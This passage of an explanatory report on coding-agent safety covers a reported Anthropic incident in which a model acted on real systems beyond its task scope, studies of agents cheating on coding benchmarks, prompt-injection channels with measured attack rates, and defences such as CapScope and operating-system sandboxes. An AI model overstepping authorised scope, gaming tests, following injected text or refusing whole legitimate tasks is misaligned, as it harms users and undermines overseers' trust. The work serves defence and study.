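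Two experiments with Mythos 5 support this change. Anthropic first showed each piece of evidence from the run separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised that the systems were real in about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently once it had committed to a plan.

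Anthropic then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead about 45% of the time. When Anthropic added a line stating that the system was live, the model never published the package by its original route. The model responded to certainty, but a serious possibility of harm wasn't enough to reliably stop it, which is much closer to recklessness than to an innocent mistake.

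In a third experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, but 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns followed it. Keeping a user's restriction in the prompt, as masking does, may therefore not be enough to make the model follow it many turns later.

Anthropic acknowledges that these replays are limited because they began midway through runs that had already gone wrong and another model judged the results. In the exercises, the models were told to attack something and ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The company is assessing its own models, and the outside evaluator METR has agreed to investigate independently.

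In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had given it internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### Cheating on coding tasks

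An agent can also misuse its privileges to pass a test without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes four ways to do this. The agent may find a copy of the solution, reconstruct the later fix from the repository's history, change the tests, or write code that works only for the tests it can see.

Researchers have measured this in different ways. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, searched records of earlier test runs in late 2025 and had people check the successful cases. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. *Reward Hacking*, from the same unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card, gives results for another set of impossible coding problems. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 SWE-Bench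 Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting.

| Source | Model | What counts as cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | o4-mini | Passing with code fitted to the tests | 5 of 498 tasks |
| CAISI | o3 | Passing after reading a newer version of the code | 2 of 498 tasks |
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | Passing an impossible task | 54.0% |
| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cheating on an impossible problem | 45.0% |
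| *Reward Hacking* | Claude Mythos Preview | Cheating on an impossible problem | 37.5% |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 | Retrieving the known fix | 63% of successful runs |

The rates aren't comparable. An agent given an impossible task can only cheat, fail or give up, so cheating should be much more common than on ordinary tasks. CAISI's figures are low partly because they include only successful cheating, and its search may have missed some cases. Attempts were more common. For example, o4-mini edited test files in eight instances, which achieved nothing because the grading software restores the tests.

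A model that retrieves a fix could sometimes have written one itself. When Jain's team blocked access to the later history and most of the internet, Opus 4.8's score fell 14 percentage points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. Before the restrictions, the model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks (63% of the 87.1% it solved). If the restrictions had no other effect, it could still solve about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the answer. Dan and colleagues got a similar result when they blocked GitHub.

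Closing the same channels lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point, but lowered the score of Composer 2.5, a model made by Jain's own company, Cursor, by 20.7 points. GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Attempts also became more frequent when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined what agents do when there is no answer to find. The 20 tasks came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel. Gui removed later changes from the repositories, blocked the network and prevented the agents from modifying anything. Each model attempted every task three times. Nearly every model still looked for the answer in at least some runs. The searches occurred on 18 of the 20 tasks and tended to be more common on harder ones. Some agents searched the whole disk rather than just the repository. They found nothing useful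 in the test container, but on a developer's machine the same searches would reach the home folder, other projects and saved credentials.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, with one flagged search that Gui considers ordinary engineering. Gui concludes that Anthropic's recent models no longer have the problem. That is hard to reconcile with Jain's finding that Opus 4.8 retrieved most of its successful fixes. The two studies used different tasks, instructions and harnesses, and Jain ran the model at its maximum effort setting. It is safer to conclude that the same model can cheat often in one setup and hardly at all in another.

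The line between research and cheating also depends on the task. Programmers read old commits to learn why code looks as it does, and Gui counts both routine browsing of the history and fixes a model remembers from training as honest. Outside a benchmark, a user may be pleased if the agent finds an existing fix. By contrast, CAISI describes a run in which o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, and disabled the check instead. In a real project, the bug would remain and the developer would lose the warning.

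### Why incident reports don't give a rate

User reports can't show how often agents delete the wrong files because, unlike the experiments on cheating, they don't come from a known number of attempts. Nobody publishes the number of ordinary runs in which such a deletion could have happened, and people rarely post about a cleanup that went well. The count of deletions is also incomplete, because some users never report a loss. A product with more users can produce more reports even if it is safer, so counting posts can't show whether Claude Code or Codex is more dangerous.

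The same problem affects claims about what would have prevented the damage. Vaughan writes that every reported GPT-5.6 deletion happened in full-access mode without a sandbox. If nine in ten users worked in that mode and the sandbox made no difference, three independent cases would still all come from full-access mode 73% of the time (0.9³). A better argument for a sandbox is that the operating system can refuse a deletion regardless of why the agent attempted it.

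Later reports also complicate Vaughan's claim. In September 2026, a user wrote in the OpenAI forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that the Documents folder on a friend's Mac had emptied on the day they first used Codex, even though full access was off. This is a single account, and the timing alone doesn't prove that Codex deleted the files.

Anthropic's investigation is unusual in reporting how many runs it reviewed. Its first review, quoted in Willison (2026), found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. These runs were evaluations in which Anthropic thought internet access might have been possible, not a sample of everyday coding, and the review missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. Most of those runs may have had no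 opportunity to reach an outside system, so dividing seven by 481 million could greatly understate the risk.

Model developers report progress in their own tests. Anthropic states that reckless and destructive actions were substantially less common with Claude Opus 4.8 than with Opus 4.7. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or circumventing controls. Tests that give both models the same situations are better evidence of a trend than a change in the number of news stories. But they don't measure a particular user's risk of losing files, which also depends on what the agent can reach from that user's machine.

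## Instructions hidden in files and command output

An agent can destroy files without any attacker, but an attacker can also cause damage by writing text that the agent will later read. In a prompt injection, the model wrongly treats such text as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a file, a web page or a command's output, because the attacker never communicates with the model directly.

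### Why a shell makes the mistake more serious

The user's request and an attacker's text can end up in the same prompt. Markers show where each part came from, but the model receives all of it as tokens. Training teaches the model to give the user's words more weight than a file's contents. This is a learned tendency, not an enforced rule like a file permission, and it sometimes fails.

When an agent with a shell follows an instruction hidden in a file or command output, the model writes a command and the harness runs it with the user's privileges, whereas a chatbot without tools would only give the user a bad answer. *SkillShield* (2026) lists the possible results as deleted files, higher privileges for the attacker, and a backdoor (a hidden way back into the machine). Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad authority uses it on behalf of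 someone who has none.

The user may not notice a successful attack, because a completed task is poor evidence that the agent did nothing else. *SecPO* (2026), which presents a method for training models to resist injection, reports 140 successful attacks on its own trained model in one set of tests. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task.

### Where the text comes from

| Channel | Who can write the text | How it reaches the model |
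|---|---|---|
| README files | Any contributor to the project | The agent opens them to learn about the project |
| Instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md` | Any contributor, if the file is in the project | The harness loads them automatically |
| Skill files, which explain how to do one kind of task | Contributors, or whoever published the skill | The agent loads them when a task seems to match |
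| Comments in source code | Contributors and the authors of libraries | The agent reads them along with the code |
| Issues | On a public project, almost anyone | The agent reads the issue it has to fix or sort |
| Web pages | The site's owner, and often its visitors | The agent looks up documentation |
| Output of tests and commands | Anyone who wrote the code or data involved | The harness returns it as an observation |

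Instruction files are especially hard to guard against because the model is supposed to follow them. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder that told a coding agent to install a known malicious package. The company says it stopped the agent before any code ran but couldn't determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code.

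Skills add a supply-chain problem, since people download them from strangers. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, which placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. The skills stole access keys, cryptocurrency wallets and passwords saved in browsers.

Issues can contain text that people don't see. GitHub, for example, doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that receives the issue's source text can read them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attacks of this kind from GitHub. In *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, Underhill (2026) reports that hidden text in Microsoft's code-management service can also lead an agent to read sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

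Instructions hidden in command output are easy to overlook because the user may trust the command. For example, a familiar test program prints any text the tests output, and a contributor may have written those tests.

### The argument and where each defence acts

The case for worrying about injection rests on four premises:

1. The agent reads text that an attacker can write.
2. The model may follow an instruction in that text.
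3. The resulting command can reach something valuable.
4. Data can leave the machine.

The first three are enough for an attacker to delete files or install a backdoor. The fourth matters only for theft. Each defence tries to make one of the premises false, or at least less likely:

| Defence | Premise it attacks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering text before the model reads it | 1 | It can miss attacks or remove useful text |
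| Training the model to ignore injected instructions | 2 | It lowers the chance of a mistake but doesn't rule one out |
| Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions | 2 | The plan often depends on that text |
| Narrowing the agent's authority | 3 | An attack can misuse whatever authority remains |
| Blocking the network | 4 | Local files are still exposed |

**Filtering** can work very well against a specific trick, such as hiding instructions in HTML comments. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed its 43 attacks on five models, with one response per attack and simulated tools. Four models resisted, and the fifth, a small, fast model, complied in about one case in five. Removing HTML comments eliminated compliance, but it also removed every legitimate hidden instruction the researchers had found. An attacker can also get past this filter by putting the same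 text somewhere visible.

The small model's result matters because developers tend to choose small, cheap models for agents that run on every new issue. Resistance also had a drawback, because some models refused the whole task. In ten runs, they refused even after the researchers had removed the hidden text.

*SecPO* cut attack success by a factor of about ten by training on attacks that adapt to the model. The attacks that still worked resembled social engineering, presenting the attacker's extra step as a normal part of the job. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

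**Separating trusted from untrusted input** is a stricter approach. In the CaMeL system, one model plans the actions from the user's request, and a second model without tools processes untrusted text. The second model can supply a value, such as a date from an email, but can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL's developers tested it on web and email tasks. Software repair is harder to plan in advance because the steps usually depend on what the agent finds in the code and error messages.

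### Rates that are now history

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the injected instructions. Some of the most quoted figures are old. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) repeats results from an earlier study that put 314 attacks in coding-rule files. Between 41% and 84% succeeded, depending on the setup. *SkillJect* (February 2026) used software that automatically improved the attacks and reported an average success rate of 80.7% across four models in Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

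Some low figures are also out of date. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Attackers have improved since then, and a model that resists one set of attacks may fail against another.

### How the harness and the task change the rate

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested three coding agents on projects that contained injected text. The table gives the attack success rate for plainly worded requests, with the share of runs in which the agent raised an alert in brackets:

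| Agent and model | Set up the project | Run the tests | Fix a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 31.0% (33.3%) | 51.3% (10.3%) | 5.0% (2.5%) |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 25.0% (32.5%) | 45.0% (2.5%) | 15.0% (5.0%) |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 17.1% (20.0%) | 11.8% (2.9%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.6% (38.9%) | 12.5% (7.5%) | 2.6% (0.0%) |

The percentages are consistent with about 35 to 40 runs per figure, so small differences mean little. But GPT-5.4 followed the injected text in about half of the test runs in Codex and about an eighth in OpenCode, a gap of roughly four standard errors. A model's rate in one harness therefore may not hold in another.

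Codex was also much more vulnerable to injected text in a test file when its task was to run the tests than when its task was to fix a bug. This may be because an agent with a specific bug to fix has a clearer idea of which steps are irrelevant.

The user's wording affected how often Claude Code raised an alert. When it was asked to set up a project, it raised an alert in 38.9% of runs with a plain request, but in only about 14% with each of three vaguer versions. The attack rate changed less.

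### Rates against attackers that practise

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) has the most detailed recent figures on these attacks in coding. The test attacks came from Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. Shade refined its attacks on earlier Claude models in 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts per scenario against the newer models. Gray Swan also built a stronger version that trained for longer on more varied attacks.

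Anthropic ran each test with and without probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows the share of injection attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the models could reason before replying.

| Model | Older attacker | Older, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger, with probes |
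|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The probes helped every model, but the stronger attacker still broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much worse against the stronger one.

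An average rate can hide very vulnerable tasks. If each attempt on Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, the older attacker would have broken almost every scenario within 200 attempts:

1 − (1 − 0.0205)^200 ≈ 98%.

It broke only 18 of 40 (45%), so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios, where the chance of success per attempt was well above 2%.

The Fable 5.1 figures mostly describe Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that receives a request when a safety classifier suspects a cybersecurity risk. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests from the older attacker and about 64% of those from the stronger one. Every successful attack by the stronger attacker was on Opus 4.8, so roughly nine in ten of the attempts it handled succeeded.

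Fable 5.1 itself answered 2,826 requests in that test without a failure. This is encouraging, but the classifier had already removed the requests it flagged as most suspicious, so the rest may have been easier to resist. Either way, users get the combined system, and in this test one of its safeguards weakened another.

The fallback may also explain why Opus 5's rate against the older attacker rose between July and September. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported a rate of 0.56%, with 13 scenarios broken, and the September figure is almost five times as high. The September tests were the first to include the fallback, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Anthropic also corrected an error by Gray Swan, which had labelled some earlier runs as "without thinking" although the models were reasoning.

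Fixed attacks succeed much less often. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. Without probes, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 0.3% chance of success against Fable 5.1 in coding scenarios. Across coding, other tools and graphical programs combined, the chance was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. For most other models, it was between 24% and 53%.

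Anthropic made those comparisons, and it tested other companies' models through public services whose safeguards are unknown. Fixed attacks also can't adjust to a new model's weaknesses. Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test, which Anthropic considers unrealistically generous to attackers, who normally don't know the target's setup and risk detection with every attempt. That is less reassuring for coding agents, because an attacker can practise privately on a popular harness and a public project.

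Newer results are mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test but is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

A good test should also count false alarms, since an agent that distrusts every file is useless. Ten of the 45 samples in UK Government BEIS's *CodeIPI*, a test for agents with bash and Python, are harmless. None of the models with reported results raised a false alarm. The test runs in a container without a network and contains fake secrets, so researchers can see whether an agent tries to take secrets without putting real ones at risk.

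### How CapScope narrows authority

CapScope, a system by Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, assumes that the model will sometimes follow injected text and limits what can happen next. In most harnesses, an agent can act on any file or command it names, as long as the sandbox allows it. CapScope instead gives each agent a list of permissions that comes from the user's request, and no text the agent reads later can add to the task's total. It works as follows:

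1. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files and folders. It predicts which files and commands the task will need.
2. Ordinary software checks this prediction, turns it into a maximum set of permissions for the task, and stores it outside the model's prompt.
3. The main agent divides the work among subagents and proposes permissions for each. The harness drops any that go beyond the maximum.
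4. The harness checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it, and refuses the call if none applies.

A permission, or capability, is a pair (e, φ). The effect e is reading, writing or executing, and φ is a test that the call's arguments have to pass, such as "the path is inside `src`". An agent with the set of permissions Σ can make a call to tool t with arguments a only if

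there is a pair (e, φ) in Σ with effect(t) = e and φ(a) = true.

A subagent can receive a permission (e, φ′) only if the maximum contains some (e, φ) such that every argument that passes φ′ also passes φ. For example, permission to write anywhere in `src` can be narrowed to permission to write one file in `src`, but not the reverse.

The checks handle some common ways around a simple rule. The harness resolves symbolic links before it compares paths, so a link inside `src` doesn't give access to a folder elsewhere. It also splits compound commands and checks each part, so permission to run `pytest` doesn't cover another command joined to it with `&&`.

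Suppose a user asks an agent to fix the web shop's failing tests. One subagent, the runner, can read and run the tests, and another, the patcher, can edit files in `src`. A contributor has planted a test that prints a fake maintenance notice with an instruction to change the shop's login code. The runner reads the notice and tries to make the change, but the harness blocks it because the runner has no write permission. A single policy for the whole task couldn't block the change, because it would have to allow edits in `src` for the repair.

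### What the CapScope experiment found

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope in the Pi harness with one small model, Qwen3.5-flash. They used five small Python projects with one bug each and put injected text in five places: a README, an `AGENTS.md` file, a skill file, a source comment and test output. The text asked for an action that would look normal in another task, such as running one of the project's own utilities. With three trials of each combination, each of four systems had 75 runs:

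| System | Injected action carried out | Bug repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden operations | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed list did not help because it covered targets such as password files and administrator commands, and the attacks involved neither. The policy tailored to the task helped somewhat, and CapScope, which adds separate permissions for each agent, helped much more.

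Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the injected action in 34 of 75 runs. Three attacks succeeded, all through `AGENTS.md`. That file was also the most effective channel under the shared policy, where attacks through it succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

CapScope made four fewer repairs than the setup with no restrictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bouras and colleagues traced its seven failures to three causes. In two runs, the initial prediction left out a permission that the repair needed. In two others, the runner found the right edit but the patcher never received it. The other three runs had fixed the bug but ran out of time.

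The average time more than doubled. Five runs that hit the 15-minute limit pulled the average up, and the median was 208 seconds. The model repeated refused calls in 27 of the 34 runs with an attempted attack, which caused part of the delay. Every run contained an injection, so the experiment doesn't measure how much CapScope slows down work when there is no attack. The needs of large migrations and long tasks are harder to predict from file names, so they would probably run into missing permissions more often than these five small repairs.

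### What CapScope leaves open

An attack can still succeed if it requires only actions the agent is allowed to take. For example, a patcher that reads a poisoned comment in `src` can make a harmful edit there because it has permission to edit those files. The injected text can also influence how the main agent describes a subtask and lead it to grant a subagent more permissions than the work requires, up to the task's maximum. Separate permissions don't help if one agent does everything, as in mini-SWE-agent, because that agent needs every permission the task requires.

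The initial prediction relies on file names, which a contributor can also choose. Bouras and colleagues didn't test attacks through file names.

CapScope isn't designed to keep data secret. It limits which folders the file-reading tool can read, but an agent can still search outside them with commands such as `grep`. Another system, Fides, addresses this by labelling data as confidential or untrusted and tracking where it goes.

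The checks also cover only the command itself. As with an edit tool, permission to run the tests lets the project's own code run, so the operating system still has to restrict the process.

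## Isolation: containers, virtual machines and operating-system sandboxes

Isolation limits what a command can do while it runs. The operating system enforces the limit, so it applies whatever the command was meant to do. A permission check, by contrast, allows or blocks a command before it runs. Anthropic points out that a sandbox still restricts an approved command that does more than its name suggests.

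Isolation doesn't make permitted actions safe. An isolated agent can still delete everything in a folder it can write to, or misuse a server it can reach. Protection therefore depends on what the environment contains and connects to, as well as on how hard it is to escape.

### Three ways to isolate a command

An operating-system sandbox runs a command on the user's machine, but with fewer permissions than the user has. A container gives a group of processes its own files and, usually, its own network settings. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system.

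For security, an important difference is whether the isolated program shares the core of the operating system with the host, the machine it runs on. The core manages files, memory and network connections for every program. (Its usual name is the kernel, but it has nothing to do with the Python kernels described earlier.)

| | Operating-system sandbox | Container | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
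| Shared with the host | The core, the installed programs and any files the rules leave open | The core and any folders the developer connects | The hardware and any folders the developer connects |
| What a flaw could expose | The user's account or, if the flaw is in the core, the whole host | The whole host, if the flaw is in the core | The host, if the flaw is in the software that runs the virtual machine |
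| Speed | Starts almost at once | Usually starts within seconds | Often slower to start, and needs memory for a second operating system |
| Convenience | Uses the tools already on the machine, though some stop working | The developer has to prepare the files and tools | The developer has to maintain another operating system |

A virtual machine is usually the strongest of the three, because its hypervisor gives a program less to attack than a shared kernel does. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers to run agents' code in isolated compute such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data. gVisor, the sandbox behind Anthropic's hosted Python interpreter, is a compromise that lets fewer requests reach the host's kernel than an ordinary container does.

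Configuration can matter more than the type of isolation. A virtual machine with open network access and the developer's home folder mounted may protect less than a simple sandbox without either. Anthropic's test incidents, for example, began with a network connection that should not have existed.

Speed matters most when an agent often has to start again. *Inside the Scaffold* describes DARS-Agent, which tries several continuations from the same point in a repair. To return to that point, it resets its container and repeats every command that led there. Returning to step 20 takes a minute if each command takes three seconds. DARS-Agent therefore branches only at certain actions, such as edits. Another agent, Moatless Tools, avoids the problem by keeping its file changes in memory and letting each attempt start from a copy.

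### SWE-agent's container and its local option

SWE-agent runs its commands in Docker containers, partly for reproducibility. Each run starts from the same image, a saved set of files, so changes left over from an earlier run can't affect the next one.

The other reason for using containers is safety. *Inside the Scaffold* found that SWE-agent and four of the other twelve agents in the study rely on containers as their main protection, and that the host's files are never directly exposed. If an agent ruins its container, the researcher can delete the container and start another.

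This protection is weaker when a developer mounts a host folder, making it available inside the container, because the agent then works on the original files. OpenHands warns users that nothing stops the agent from deleting or modifying files mounted into its workspace.

SWE-ReX can also run SWE-agent's commands directly on the user's machine instead of in a container. This local option adds no sandbox, so the commands run with the user's permissions. It is convenient for debugging and reasonable on a machine that is already isolated. But the agent's code is the same in either case, so a developer can't tell from that code alone whether its commands are contained.

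Product names can also mislead. OpenHands' *Process Sandbox* runs the agent server as an ordinary process with "no sandbox isolation", and OpenHands recommends it only for controlled environments.

### One sandbox, step by step

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, describe a complete sandbox that needs neither Docker nor administrator rights. They built it to train a model with 14 billion parameters to search and edit files from the shell. The model attempted each task four times with up to six turns per attempt, so training required many short commands. Each command goes through these steps:

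1. **Filter the text.** Ordinary software rejects commands that match known patterns for deleting folders with all their contents, or for a fork bomb, a program that copies itself until the machine stops responding. These commands could do damage even inside the permitted folder.
2. **Remove the network.** A launcher starts a new process in its own network namespace, a private view of the network that has no connection to the outside. The command can't upload files or contact other machines.
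3. **Close the input.** The launcher connects the process to an empty input, so it can't hang on a question.
4. **Block extra privileges.** The process sets a flag that prevents it, and every program it starts, from gaining more rights. A program such as `sudo` then can't give it administrator rights.
5. **Restrict the files.** The process turns on Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program limit its own access. The command can read and write in the task's folder, and can read files and run programs in a fixed set of system folders. It can't change files anywhere else.
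6. **Run the command.** The process moves to the task's folder and starts bash. Every program that bash starts inherits the restrictions.
7. **Watch the clock.** A watchdog, which is a process outside the sandbox, collects the output. If the command reaches its time limit (10 seconds in the experiments), the watchdog kills the whole session.

Let P be the command and everything it starts, W the task's folder, R the system folders and T the time limit. Su and Wen state the sandbox's guarantees as

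writes(P) ⊆ W, reads(P) ⊆ W ∪ R, net(P) = ∅, time(P) ≤ T.

In words, the command writes only in W, reads only in W and R, has no network, and runs no longer than T.

Suppose the web shop's folder is W and the agent writes a faulty script. The result depends on what the script tries to do:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete photos in the user's home folder | Landlock refuses |
| Read a password file in the home folder | Landlock refuses |
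| Email the shop's customers | The script finds no network |
| Change the system as administrator | The script can't gain the rights |
| Run an endless loop | The watchdog stops it after 10 seconds |
| Delete the shop's own code | It succeeds |

Landlock can't prevent the last accident because the agent needs permission to remove files in W. The filter might stop a shell command that deletes the code, but it could miss a Python script that does the same thing, which is also the weakness of a blocklist inside Python. It could also reject a legitimate cleanup. Keeping a copy of the folder elsewhere is better protection.

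The specification leaves other gaps. It sets no limit on memory, disk space or the number of processes, so a script could still overload the machine for a few seconds. It doesn't mention environment variables, which may contain passwords. A program could also start its own session, which the watchdog's signal might not reach, although Landlock and the lack of network access would still restrict it.

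These guarantees also rest on the sandbox's design alone. Su and Wen's experiments measured how well the model completed its tasks, not how well the sandbox resisted attacks. The design suits short jobs on local files, but an agent in this sandbox couldn't download a library or run a three-minute test suite.

### What Codex and Claude Code do by default

Codex and Claude Code both build their sandboxes with Seatbelt on macOS and Bubblewrap on Linux. Seatbelt is part of macOS, while Bubblewrap is a program that uses namespaces to give a command a restricted view of the machine. The main difference is that Codex turns its sandbox on by default and Claude Code does not.

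The Codex column below follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Sandbox* as of May and June 2026. The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's documentation from October 2026, and most of that column applies only after the user turns on the sandbox.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | On | Off |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary folders | The working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
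| What commands can read | On Linux, the whole disk unless the user denies a path | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files, unless the user denies a path |
| Network | Off | No sites allowed at first |
| The project's Git folder | Read-only | Writable, except for its hooks and settings |
| Windows without a Linux layer | Has its own sandbox | Has no sandbox |

The table's entry on what Codex can read comes from the source code that Barbaste and colleagues examined. OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026) describes three built-in profiles that fit the table: read-only, write access to the workspace, and full access.

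By default, therefore, the operating system enforces limits on Codex, while Claude Code relies on permission checks. This difference doesn't prove that Codex causes less damage in practice, because users can switch off its sandbox, as most of those who reported the GPT-5.6 deletions had done.

By default, Codex's sandbox blocks writes to the project's .git folder, which protects the local history from a cleanup command that deletes too much. But a commit also has to write to that folder, so the agent normally can't make one without leaving the sandbox.

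The sandboxes also differ in what they cover. OpenAI states that Codex's limits apply to its built-in file operations as well as to commands. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. If a user blocks a password file in the sandbox settings, shell commands can't read it, but Claude Code's file-reading tool still can unless a permission rule forbids it. To cover everything, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container or Anthropic's own sandbox program.

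Claude Code may also run commands outside the sandbox even when the user has turned it on. By default, this happens if a necessary program is missing or the platform is unsupported. The model can also request to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and in the mode that skips permission prompts, the retry runs without approval. Users can turn off these retries and prevent Claude Code from starting without its sandbox. Both settings are sensible for an agent that works unattended.

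Setting up a sandbox can weaken other protections on the machine. Recent versions of Ubuntu restrict the namespaces that Bubblewrap needs, because attackers have used them to reach flaws in the kernel. OpenAI instructs users to lift this restriction for every program on the machine, while Anthropic instructs them to exempt only Bubblewrap, which is safer.

Many other harnesses have no operating-system sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found that building one takes thousands of lines of code, and that some large projects, including OpenCode, choose not to have one. Pi's developers argue that a partial sandbox inside the harness's own process "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". This is a good argument against weak checks inside the harness, but not against limits that the operating system enforces.

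Studies disagree about whether Gemini CLI has a sandbox. *Inside the Scaffold* lists it as having no isolation, while Barbaste and colleagues describe a sandbox that works on several platforms. The studies examined different versions, which may explain the difference. Users should check whether the sandbox is active in their installed version, not just whether the product offers one.

### Harm that doesn't require an escape

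An agent can cause harm from inside a sandbox even if the isolation works perfectly. Four situations are especially difficult.

**The sandbox contains credentials.** Suppose the developer mounts the shop's folder in a container, and the folder includes a key for the payment service. The container protects the developer's other files, but if it can reach the payment service, a test can still charge real credit cards. Environment variables create the same problem. Docker lets users copy them from the host into its agent sandboxes, where they remain.

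OpenAI similarly warns that when Codex runs with full access inside a development container, a malicious project could steal anything available there, including Codex's own credentials. OpenAI therefore recommends this setup only for projects the user trusts.

If a sandbox leaves the network open, a mistaken script can contact real customers, and injected instructions can send private code to an attacker. A list of permitted sites reduces this risk, but data can still leave through a large permitted site. Anthropic gives GitHub as an example, because permitting the whole site gives access to an attacker's projects as well as the user's own.

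By default, Claude Code's network filter checks the name of the requested site but not the encrypted contents of the traffic. Anthropic acknowledges that a program might exploit this to reach a site that is not on the allowed list. OpenAI describes a stricter policy for its own use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

A package mirror, which is a server with copies of public software packages, lets an agent install libraries without general internet access. But a package can contain harmful code, and installing it may run that code. The sandbox limits the immediate damage, but if the agent adds the package to the project's requirements, the developer may later install it outside the sandbox.

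If the mirror fetches missing packages from the internet, it has an outside connection that the sandbox lacks, and an attacker could try to misuse it. If the mirror accepts uploads, the agent could publish a package that other people install, as a Claude model did on a public repository during Anthropic's misconfigured tests. A read-only mirror with a fixed set of reviewed packages avoids most of these problems, but somebody has to maintain it.

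**People or programs outside the sandbox trust the agent's output.** A sandboxed agent can put a harmful change in `shop.py`. The change can't reach the developer's other files while the code runs in the sandbox, but it may when the developer runs the shop outside it. Code editors and other programs also read project files and may act on them automatically. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, July 2026) reports on research into this kind of weakness in leading coding agents.

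Codex and Claude Code make some sensitive files read-only, even in folders the agent can write to. Anthropic explains that a command able to edit Claude Code's settings could grant itself more permissions, or have Claude Code start another program outside the sandbox. But a harness can't protect the shop's source code this way, because the agent's job is to change it. The developer still has to review the changes, and should first run the new code in isolation.

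### Access that useful work requires

Closing every connection would solve some of these problems, but it would also stop the agent from doing ordinary work. It may need the internet to install a library, or a database to test the shop. Anthropic's documentation lists several tools that fail in Claude Code's sandbox:

- Docker commands don't work.
- Most database programs can't connect, even to a permitted server, because they don't use the filter through which the sandbox sends its traffic.
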